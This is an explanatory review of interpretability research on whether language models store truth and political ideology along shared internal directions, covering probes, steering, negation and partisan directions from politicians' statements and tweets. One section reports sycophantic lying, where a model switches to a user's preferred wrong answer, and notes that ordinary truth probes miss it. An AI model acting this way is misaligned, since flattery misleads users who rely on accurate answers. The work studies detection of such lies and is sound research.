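# Do truth and political ideology share internal directions in language models?

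## What does it mean for two concepts to share a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It computes many internal numbers to make each prediction. The field of interpretability tries to work out what a model has learned from these numbers, not just from its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the current state of the field. Researchers can train a simple classifier on a model's internal numbers to tell true statements from false ones, at least for plain facts. They can use much the same method to tell whether a model is writing in the voice of a liberal or a conservative. If the two signals overlap, it is hard to use one without the other, for instance to detect a model's false statements or remove its political slant.

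In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score texts for use in training other models, to prefer true statements. The reward models usually came to prefer left-leaning statements as well. Fulay and colleagues measured the scores but not the internal numbers behind them, so their result leaves open whether truth and ideology overlap inside the model.

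### Activations, directions and probes

"The city of Toronto is in Canada" is a fact, while "Paid family leave should be mandated by law" is a policy opinion. The first has a false counterpart, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and the second has an opposing one, "Paid family leave should be voluntary".

A model splits a statement into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model often used in this research, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The vector a model computes for a token at a given layer is called an activation.

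Each layer reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. In symbols, r_new = r_old + a + m, where a comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and m comes from a small network that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for every possible next token, and a better match makes that token more probable. Because attention carries information along the sentence, the activation at the full stop after "Canada" can hold information about the whole statement.

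An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some concept varies. If d is a vector of length one pointing along the line, the dot product x·d (the sum of the products of matching entries) gives the position of activation x along it. The simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activation for many false statements from the average for many true ones. The result is called the mean-difference direction, and the same subtraction with left-leaning and right-leaning texts gives an ideology direction. Several directions together span a subspace, as two lines span a plane. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, describes layers that write into small subspaces of the residual stream for later layers to read.

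The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store concepts as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists truthfulness and political ideology among the concepts the hypothesis covers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all are. Asking whether truth and ideology share a direction requires only that the weak version hold for those two concepts.

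A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a label from a score w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a set of weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit the probe on some labelled statements and test it on others. A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For a truth probe, an AUROC of 0.9 means that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one 90% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe still distinguishes the two classes but ranks them in reverse. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.28 for a probe trained in a setting where the user expects falsehoods and tested on ordinary statements.

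A probe can detect a concept accurately even if its weights do not point along the concept's direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a case in which truth lies along one direction and an irrelevant feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, classifies more accurately here by tilting its weights away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the other feature. "The truth direction" can therefore mean either the line along which true and false statements differ or the weights that best separate them, and a comparison with ideology may give different results for each.

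Probes only measure activations, so researchers test what a direction does by changing activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αd, where the size of α sets how far the activations shift and its sign sets whether they shift along d or opposite to it. Ablation removes the component along the direction, x′ = x − (x·d)d, so every statement has the same value along it. For example, one could steer activations toward the political right along an ideology direction, check that the model's answer on family leave changes, and then test whether its answer about where Chicago is changes too.

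### Three senses of "share"

In the geometric sense, two concepts share a direction if their directions point partly the same way. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. When the cosine is near zero, moving along one direction barely changes the position along the other. But models appear to represent more features than their internal space has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, and the features' directions then cannot all be at right angles.

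Two concepts share a direction in the predictive sense if a probe trained on one also predicts the other. One can test this by training a probe on statements like the Toronto one, running it on the two family-leave statements and many similar pairs, and checking whether its scores separate left from right.

Two concepts share a direction in the causal sense if changing one changes how the model behaves on the other. If steering a model toward the political right makes it worse at identifying which country a city is in, ideology and truth are causally linked, whatever the angle between their directions.

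Two concepts can overlap on one of these three measures and not on another. Suppose a model stores truth along one axis and ideology along another at right angles, so that the cosine is 0. Now collect political claims of which 70% of the left-leaning ones and 30% of the right-leaning ones are true. A perfect truth probe that uses only the truth axis will rank a random left-leaning claim above a random right-leaning one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Its AUROC for ideology is therefore 0.70, even though the two directions have no geometric overlap. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports the same effect in an experiment on synthetic text. A probe detected a concept in a representation that lacked the concept's own feature, because a correlated feature was present, and the probe's accuracy rose with the correlation.

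Conversely, two sets of probe weights can point in similar directions because they agree on dimensions along which activations hardly vary, and this agreement doesn't help prediction. Ying and colleagues compared truth probes from different domains and found that the plain cosine between them explained only 56% of the variation in how well a probe for one domain worked on another. Two domains can also have something in common even when a probe fails to transfer between them. In their tests, probes for ordinary truth did barely better than guessing on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user, but a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

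A probe's success is also weak evidence about what causes a model's behaviour, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. Belinkov (2021) listed this among the method's main limitations in *Probing Classifiers*, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) still listed it as an open problem in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For example, the general truth direction of Ying and colleagues separated true from false across all their domains, but steering along it made a Llama model slightly worse at favouring correct answers over wrong ones. Steering along most of the domain-specific directions made it slightly better. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered the truth label perfectly, but small pushes along the fitted direction had no ordered effect on how often the model answered truthfully. That null result is weak evidence, because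 the model gave no truthful answers before the push and the test could only have detected an increase.

Evidence is mixed on how well the cosine between two directions predicts whether steering along one affects the other. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes from pairs of antonyms, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. They steered a word along one axis and asked the model to rate it on another. Steering "piano" toward beautiful tends to make the model rate it as softer, and across pairs of axes, the size of these side effects closely followed the cosine. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran a similar comparison on seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, in four models. In that study, the cosine only modestly predicted how steering one behaviour affected another. The cosine may simply be a better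 predictor for word associations than for behaviours, and it is not clear which of these truth and ideology resemble.

Steering along one concept's direction can also affect another concept when their directions don't overlap. Later layers combine their inputs non-linearly, so a change along one direction at layer 15 can alter a computation about something else at layer 25. A hard enough push in any direction can also damage a model's output generally, and a drop in factual accuracy after political steering might reflect only this general damage. Raj therefore compared each learned direction with random directions of the same length, and any causal claim about truth and ideology needs the same control.

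### What the labels stand for

Whether truth and ideology share a direction depends on how statements are labelled, and the labels are narrower than the words "truth" and "ideology" suggest. In practice, a statement is "true" if a dataset's answer key lists it as true. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial facts, for which the difference between being labelled true and being true hardly matters. Fulay and colleagues, however, had language models generate some of their facts and falsehoods, and judged on inspection that 90–95% were objectively true or false. They list as false the statement that the earth's population is about 6 billion, which was true around 2000. Ying and colleagues include an ethical category in which telling a jury the correct information counts as "true", so a probe trained on that category to detect truth learns a moral judgement.

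The meaning of "ideology" varies more, because the label can describe a speaker, a party or a sentence. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted models to write statements as each of 552 US politicians. They then trained probes to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. Fulay and colleagues labelled each statement as left-leaning or right-leaning in TwinViews-13k, a collection of 13,855 pairs matched by topic, with one statement from each side. If a conservative senator remarked that Toronto is in Canada, Kim and colleagues' method would give that text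 the senator's score, but TwinViews-13k would have no label for it. Directions fitted to such different labels may differ from one another, however each relates to truth.

Datasets often mix two kinds of political claims, factual and normative. A factual claim is about how things are, whether or not it is true, such as the claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election. A normative claim, such as the family-leave sentence, is about how things ought to be, and evidence alone can't settle it. Many political sentences make both kinds of claim. For example, one left-leaning statement in TwinViews-13k is that investing in clean energy will create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future. This both predicts effects and recommends a policy. Its right-leaning counterpart is that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. Fulay and colleagues also point out that a factual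 matter can become political, as climate change did.

For this reason, truth and ideology can be statistically linked even in a model that keeps the two concepts apart. If the answer key marks one camp's factual claims true more often than the other's, the truth and ideology labels correlate, and that correlation affects the directions computed from them. If each axis in the toy case, with its 70% and 30%, runs from 0 to 1, subtracting the average right-leaning activation from the average left-leaning one gives a direction that moves 1 along the ideology axis and 0.4 along the truth axis. Its cosine with the truth axis is 0.37, entirely because of the choice of claims, since the model stored the concepts at right angles. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns generally that a direction recovered from limited data may pick up other factors that occur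 alongside the concept. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and argues that what a direction predicts, and what it does, depends on how outside labels match the model's own distribution of answers.

### Two opposite worries

A truth probe might partly detect political ideology. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee trained truth probes on uncontroversial facts, where they were 94–99% accurate, and then applied them to contested claims on topics such as election integrity, climate change and COVID-19. With no political instruction to the model, the standard linear probe gave claims that liberals tend to endorse a median 86% probability of being true. This is not necessarily bias when the claims are factual, since a probe should mark a well-supported statement about the climate as true. Pairs of opposing normative claims, such as left and right positions on family leave, make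 a cleaner test because facts alone don't settle which side is right. A pure truth probe should therefore separate left from right no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. A clear departure from 0.5 would mean that the probe detects something besides truth, though this could be wording or tone rather than ideology.

Conversely, removing political slant could also remove knowledge. A method such as LEACE, a formula that erases all linearly readable information about a label, also erases any part of the truth signal that lies in the directions it removes. For the simpler operation of ablating only the ideology direction, the loss can be roughly estimated from the cosine c between the truth and ideology directions. Ablation leaves the truth direction with √(1 − c²) of its length, which is 95% at a cosine of 0.3 and 60% at 0.8. Modest overlap should therefore cause little loss on average, but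 the loss could be concentrated in the factual claims that divide the parties. The model might do worse on those while still placing Toronto correctly. Someone who suspects a truth detector of political bias might erase ideology from the activations before training it, and would then risk making it less accurate on those same contested claims.

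## How do language models represent truth?

Both worries are about what a truth probe detects, which depends on how researchers build it. Marks and Tegmark set out the usual procedure in 2023 with experiments on Llama 2 models. Most later studies follow it, but their results make it hard to believe that a model has a single truth direction that works in every setting.

### Building a truth probe

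Researchers build truth probes using statements that are uncontroversially true or false. For each large city, Marks and Tegmark wrote one sentence placing it in the right country and one placing it in a wrong country. They sampled the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" might have been mostly true, and a probe could have succeeded by detecting that word. They made similar datasets from translations of Spanish words and from number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

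To choose which activation to use, Marks and Tegmark ran a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on the true statement about Toronto, followed by "This statement is:", and saved the activations. Then they ran it on the false statement about Chicago and swapped in the saved activations one at a time, a technique called patching. If a swap makes the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that activation carries information the model uses. Swaps had this effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They chose the activation at the statement's full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole statement but hasn't begun to answer.

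The full stop also prevents an error. Without it, the last token is part of the answer, such as "Canada", so a probe can pick up which word is there instead of whether the statement is true. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this in six small models by probing the embeddings, the vectors that exist before any layer runs. These should contain no truth signal, yet without the full stop the average AUROC was 0.534. With it, the AUROC was 0.5, the level of chance.

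The simplest direction to compute from these activations is the mean difference, d. An alternative is w = Σ⁻¹d, where the matrix Σ describes how activations vary and correlate within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to dimensions in which statements of the same class vary widely. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same Σ, logistic regression converges to w, given enough data.

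Because an activation contains thousands of numbers, a probe might seem to find structure that the model never learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested for this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for all four with the trained weights.

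Researchers next test probes on new topics, where a probe that has learned only about one subject should fail. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

The last step tests whether the model uses the direction. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the model's activations on false Spanish translations, scaled to move an average false statement to an average true one as measured by the probe. On their scale, 0 means no effect on the model's answer, and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction for city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13, though both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter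 model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between w and d in three newer models. They chose steering strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. In all three models, the best direction for steering truthfulness was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. However, the mean difference had the weakest effect in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, where Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) steered 16 models along four kinds of truth direction and measured how much more the correct answer's probability moved than a random answer's. This may be because they steered at the token just before the answer but had computed the mean difference at the end of the sentence.

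### Why negation broke early probes

Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that a well-known early truth probe, trained on plain statements, failed on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark took such failures as a sign that probes might detect something that only correlates with truth in their training data.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler gave a more exact explanation in 2024, in which true and false statements separate along two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true whether or not a statement contains "not". The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. They model an activation as

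a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2. The table below gives the positions of four statements about Toronto, measured from μ. The last column gives their scores on a mean-difference probe fitted to affirmative statements only. That probe points along t_G + t_P, so its score is the position along t_G plus twice the position along t_P.

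| Statement | Label | Position along t_G | Position along t_P | Score on affirmative-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada | true | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Toronto is in Japan | false | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Toronto is not in Japan | true | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Toronto is not in Canada | false | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The probe perfectly separates true from false affirmative statements, but it ranks false negated statements above true ones. A sentence's position along t_P is positive whenever it mentions Toronto together with Canada, even if it denies that Toronto is in Canada. Marks and Tegmark had suspected such a feature, which they called "close association".

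With data that include all four kinds of statement, one can recover both directions by taking the mean difference separately for affirmative and negated statements. In the example, this gives (2, 4) and (2, −4). Adding them gives (4, 0), which lies along t_G, and subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 8), which lies along t_P.

Vicidomini did this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but only 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated facts. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that in the larger Qwen3-32B, the general direction scored 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. The same direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 when the researchers applied it unchanged to 200 new statements in each of 15 models. But although it ranked statements well overall, it recognised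 only half of the true ones in the median model at a threshold that let through 1% of the false ones.

When a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, its performance on negated ones depends on the relative lengths of the general direction, t_G, and the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P. In the model above, the probe's average score for true negated statements minus its average score for false ones is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². True negated statements therefore score higher on average than false ones if t_G is longer than t_P, and lower if it is shorter.

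Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the balance between the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions shifts as a model processes a statement. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12, each accounted for about a third. The general direction became dominant in the middle layers, after which the probe also worked on negated statements. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the computation, and that the layer Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler studied happened to fall in that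 stage.

Probing a model at the wrong layer can thus make it seem to represent truth less consistently than it does. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, so some of the failures in that model may disappear a few layers later.

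### One direction or several?

Even at a good layer, a direction that works for simple facts can fail on claims that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that count cities, such as the claim that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on the same kind of claim about only two cities reached 0.57. Performance also declined on arithmetic, where a probe trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. The researchers did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so the models may simply not have worked out the harder cases. Many factual disputes in politics, such as whether crime rose under a given government, also require comparing figures, and a probe trained on city locations may be of little use for judging them.

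The truth direction also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements. The question didn't always make probes transfer worse to other kinds of statement. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums scored 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it. Still, a comparison between truth and ideology could give a different result if only the truth statements come with an instruction.

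Ying and colleagues tested different kinds of truth rather than different levels of difficulty. Their statements included definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and the ethical category described earlier. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others.

The exception was sycophantic lying. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie and paired it with a case in which the model kept its original answer. Probes for ordinary truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these pairs. Political conversations often include a user's stated opinion, so a probe validated on plain facts could miss similar behaviour there.

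Their probe trained on every domain did detect these lies, so some direction common to all the domains must exist. Single-domain probes probably miss it because, like the affirmative-only probe, they mix the general direction with others that happen to work in their training data. Ying and colleagues separated the two kinds of direction. They first found directions common to all the domains, the best of which classified between 85% and 100% of statements correctly, depending on the domain. After removing these and others that several domains shared, they still found directions that separated true from false in one domain and did little better than chance elsewhere. They describe truth as a spectrum from general to specific directions. Their domains did not include political claims, so we do not know where a probe for politically contested facts would fall on that spectrum.

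All of these methods treat false as the opposite of true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added statements that are neither, using invented names that a model could not have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained one probe to pick out true statements, another for false ones and a third for invented ones, in models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. If true and false were exact opposites, the first two probes would point in opposite directions along one line. Their best method scored 1.93 on a measure that is 1 for a single line and 2 for two perpendicular lines. This result depends on the third class, however. The averages of two classes always lie on a line, and a probe for true statements may tilt away from that line only because it must also exclude invented ones.

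Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that ordinary two-way probes often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence, even when the probes could abstain. They argue that contested claims can pose the same problem, though they tested only invented names.

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for truth directions by their effects on behaviour. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements and used optimisation to find up to five mutually perpendicular directions that could flip the answers. Ablating random mixtures of the five turned correct answers into wrong ones 100% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 97.3% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, but only 27.1% of the time in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Some of these directions may not represent truth, because the search rewarded any direction that produced "Yes" to a false statement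 when added and "No" to a true one when removed. A direction for saying yes would do both. They penalised changes to the model's responses on unrelated instructions, but this would not fully rule out such a direction.

If several directions represent truth, comparing ideology with only one of them isn't enough. An ideology direction could be perpendicular to the truth direction found using statements about cities and still overlap with another truth direction that matters more for political facts.

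### Truth, plausibility and consensus

Language models learn by predicting text, so a supposed truth direction might only separate probable text from improbable text. Negated statements are a good test of this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe that tracked probability would therefore score many false negated statements above true ones. Marks and Tegmark trained such a probe on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, and it did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth were opposed. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements did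 much better, which rules out the simplest version of the idea that truth probes only detect probable text.

The truth signal may also depend on familiarity. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typos, translating them or reordering their words to sound like Yoda, then trained new probes on the altered text. For simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less probable to the model. It also fell when the test included only questions the model had answered correctly. Facts about history were more fragile than those about marketing or sociology. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested unfamiliar content instead of unfamiliar wording. Across 21 models, treating some statements about made-up things as true changed which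 other statements counted as true. The change was larger for things unknown to the model than for things from fiction.

These results show that the signal is weaker for unfamiliar text, but not that it measures familiarity. A signal that measures truth could also weaken, because a model that can't interpret a garbled sentence can't assess whether it is true.

Consensus is harder to rule out than probability. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot use their uncontroversial statements to distinguish what is true from what is widely believed, or from what educated people believe. For one of their more varied test sets, they took claims that people had rated as true or false and kept only those on which the raters agreed. This made the labels more reliable but removed the claims that could have helped distinguish truth from consensus.

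*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence against the consensus reading. The researchers trained a probe to separate statements that people of a past era believed from statements that were false for that era, and found it almost perpendicular to their truth probe. This suggests that a model can represent what people once believed separately from what is true. But those beliefs are no longer widely held, so present-day consensus could still be part of the truth direction. The researchers also caution that their truth probe may track coherence or likelihood.

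Popular misconceptions are a closer test, because many people give the false answer today. Vicidomini found that a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.938 on common facts but only 0.638 on a mixture that included questions about misconceptions. A full linear probe, which can combine many directions, scored 0.841 on the mixture, so much of the information was present but not along a single direction. The mixture also contained obscure facts that this small model mostly didn't know, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the misconceptions.

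One account of how truth directions form suggests why truth and consensus might be hard to separate. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. In such text, recognising that earlier statements are true helps predict the next one. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. Experiments on pretrained models supported the same pattern.

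On this account, a truth direction reflects which statements tend to appear in the same texts as known facts. Partisan claims also cluster, since an article that makes one conservative claim is likely to make another. Training could therefore produce an ideology direction in the same way, and it would overlap with the truth direction if one side's claims appeared more often alongside plain facts in the training text. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this, but overlap could arise this way without anyone training a model to favour a party.

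Which reading is right matters for contested political facts. A probe that scores a well-supported claim about climate change as true could be tracking either the evidence or the agreement among reliable sources, since both support the claim. The two differ when the evidence favours a claim that most of the training text rejects. A consensus probe would then score the claim as false, and if the prevailing view belonged mostly to one party, the error would look like political bias. A truth probe will also give a score to a normative claim, such as the one about family leave, and the tests with invented cities suggest that the score may be confident.

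## How do language models represent political ideology?

Researchers can look up whether a factual statement such as "Toronto is in Canada" is true, but no reference work lists how conservative a sentence is. Those looking for an ideology direction therefore usually take their labels from politicians, whose positions political scientists have measured for decades.

### Predicting voting records

Kim and colleagues used DW-NOMINATE, which places members of the US Congress on a liberal-to-conservative scale based on how they voted on every bill. The method gives each member a position and adjusts the positions until they reproduce the votes as closely as possible, so members who usually vote together end up close together.

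Kim and colleagues gave three 7-billion-parameter chat models one prompt for each of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019–2021. Each prompt asked for a statement by the politician and started the model's reply with "In 2019", the politician's name and "said that". They recorded the activations at this point, before the model wrote the statement.

They probed the output of each attention head before it joins the residual stream. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gave 1,024 probes per model. Every probe was a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. They trained each one on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the order is the same.

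| Model | Best single head | Layer of that head | 32 best heads averaged | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.854 | 15 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.846 | 16 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 24 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Many heads in layers 10 to 20 reached about 0.8. For the last column, Kim and colleagues applied the probes trained on politicians to 400 news outlets without retraining them. Each prompt consisted of an outlet's name followed by "reported that". Kim and colleagues then compared the probes' predictions with ratings of each outlet's slant from politically balanced panels.

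Non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, with best correlations between 0.84 and 0.87, so a linear probe seems to capture most of the information that a non-linear one does. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes' success was not just a result of having many activations to choose from.

But party membership alone could produce much of the correlation. Suppose two parties are the same size and every member of one votes to the left of every member of the other. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would have a correlation of 0.75. If it instead ordered them with a rank correlation of r within each party, the overall correlation would be 0.75 + 0.25r. On these assumptions, 0.854 implies an r of about 0.42. The best Llama 2 head thus seems to carry some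 information about which Democrats and Republicans are moderate, but far less than a correlation of 0.854 would suggest. Some of the correlation may also be luck, since this head was the best of 1,024.

### A partisan direction in tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. Tam ran each tweet through the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, saved the residual stream at the last token in every layer, and fitted a logistic regression at each layer to predict the author's party, which gives a partisan direction.

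In the first few layers, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It passed 0.92 by layer 14 and rose slowly to 0.945 in the last layer. Tam concentrated on layer 18, where the cross-validated AUROC was 0.935. When Tam asked the model which party the author belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but the gap suggests that the activations contain party information that the model doesn't use in its answer.

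A third study, *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025), found the political signal later in the model. The study gave three models statements that a person with a given outlook, such as a liberal or a conservative, would or would not agree with. The two kinds of statement separated clearly only in the last third of the layers. This is compatible with the other results because the studies measured different things. Cintas and colleagues looked at the directions along which activations vary most, and a probe can detect a signal well before it dominates that variation. A head in layer 15 can add ideological information to the residual stream, which then carries it through the later layers, as Tam's figures suggest.

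The plain mean-difference direction did much worse in Tam's data, with an AUROC of 0.715 at layer 18. Tam concluded that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, which a single line between the two averages can't capture. That may be right, but the same gap can appear when party affects only one dimension.

Suppose that Republican and Democratic tweets differ on average by 1 unit along one axis. A tweet's position on this axis also depends on its formality, which is unrelated to party and has a standard deviation of 1, and on random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A second axis, at right angles to the first, measures only formality. The mean difference points along the first axis, where variation in formality makes the two parties harder to separate. If all the distributions are normal, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.74. A probe that subtracts the second position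 from the first cancels out formality and reaches 0.92. This gap is nearly as large as Tam's, and it comes entirely from correlated background variation. The subtraction makes the same correction as multiplying by Σ⁻¹ in the truth probes.

In this example, the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the probe's weights is 0.71, so a comparison with truth could give different results depending on which is used.

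Labeling tweets by topic as well as party would help to test Tam's explanation. Two party labels give only one difference between averages, but topic labels would allow a separate one for each topic, such as taxes, guns or immigration. If partisanship has several dimensions, the resulting directions should differ.

### Breaking the direction into features

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the partisan direction consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary of directions. It approximates an activation x as b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Because only a few features are active at once, a feature often responds to something a person can name.

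Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. A probe that used only the feature strengths had an AUROC of 0.911 at layer 18, so the dictionary kept most of the party information. Tam then took the ten features with the largest weights in this probe and read the 30 tweets that activated each one most strongly.

Five of the ten features had recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration, and all 30 of its top tweets came from Republicans. Another responded to progressive advocacy, and its top tweets were all Democratic. The other three responded to Republican opposition rhetoric, crime and inflation, and social justice advocacy on abortion and guns. For each of these three, at least 28 of the top 30 tweets leaned toward one party. The remaining five features were harder to interpret. One responded to heated language from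 both sides, and its top tweets were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

These descriptions are partly a matter of judgement. The first paper describes the all-Democratic feature as being about voting rights and democracy, while Tam's follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), describes the same feature as progressive legislative advocacy and acknowledges that the inspection was interpretive. In the base model, the social justice feature was also weakly active on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

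The feature for attacks on Biden also shows how a partisan direction can depend on when its training data was written. The feature identifies Republicans because a Democrat was president for the last two years of the data. Under Donald Trump, criticism of the administration came mostly from Democrats. A probe trained only on tweets from his presidency might weight some features differently, even if neither party had changed its policies.

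### Is one left–right axis enough?

Political views don't always line up from left to right. For example, a voter can favour both high taxes and strict immigration rules. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore divided ideology into four dimensions: economic (equality or market), diplomatic (globe or nation), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition). They count the first side of each pair as left. They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write statements about each event from both sides. They then fitted directions for each dimension in eight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

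In an early layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, correlated at 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Hu and colleagues concluded that the model's early layers mix up left and right and that the four political dimensions separate in later layers.

The figure of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a method that finds the direction along which pairs of opposing statements differ most, and that difference may be in wording, especially in early layers. This method was also the least accurate of the three tested at telling left from right. The low correlation in later layers might also be due to differences in vocabulary, since the economic statements are about taxes and jobs and the civil ones are about guns and voting rights.

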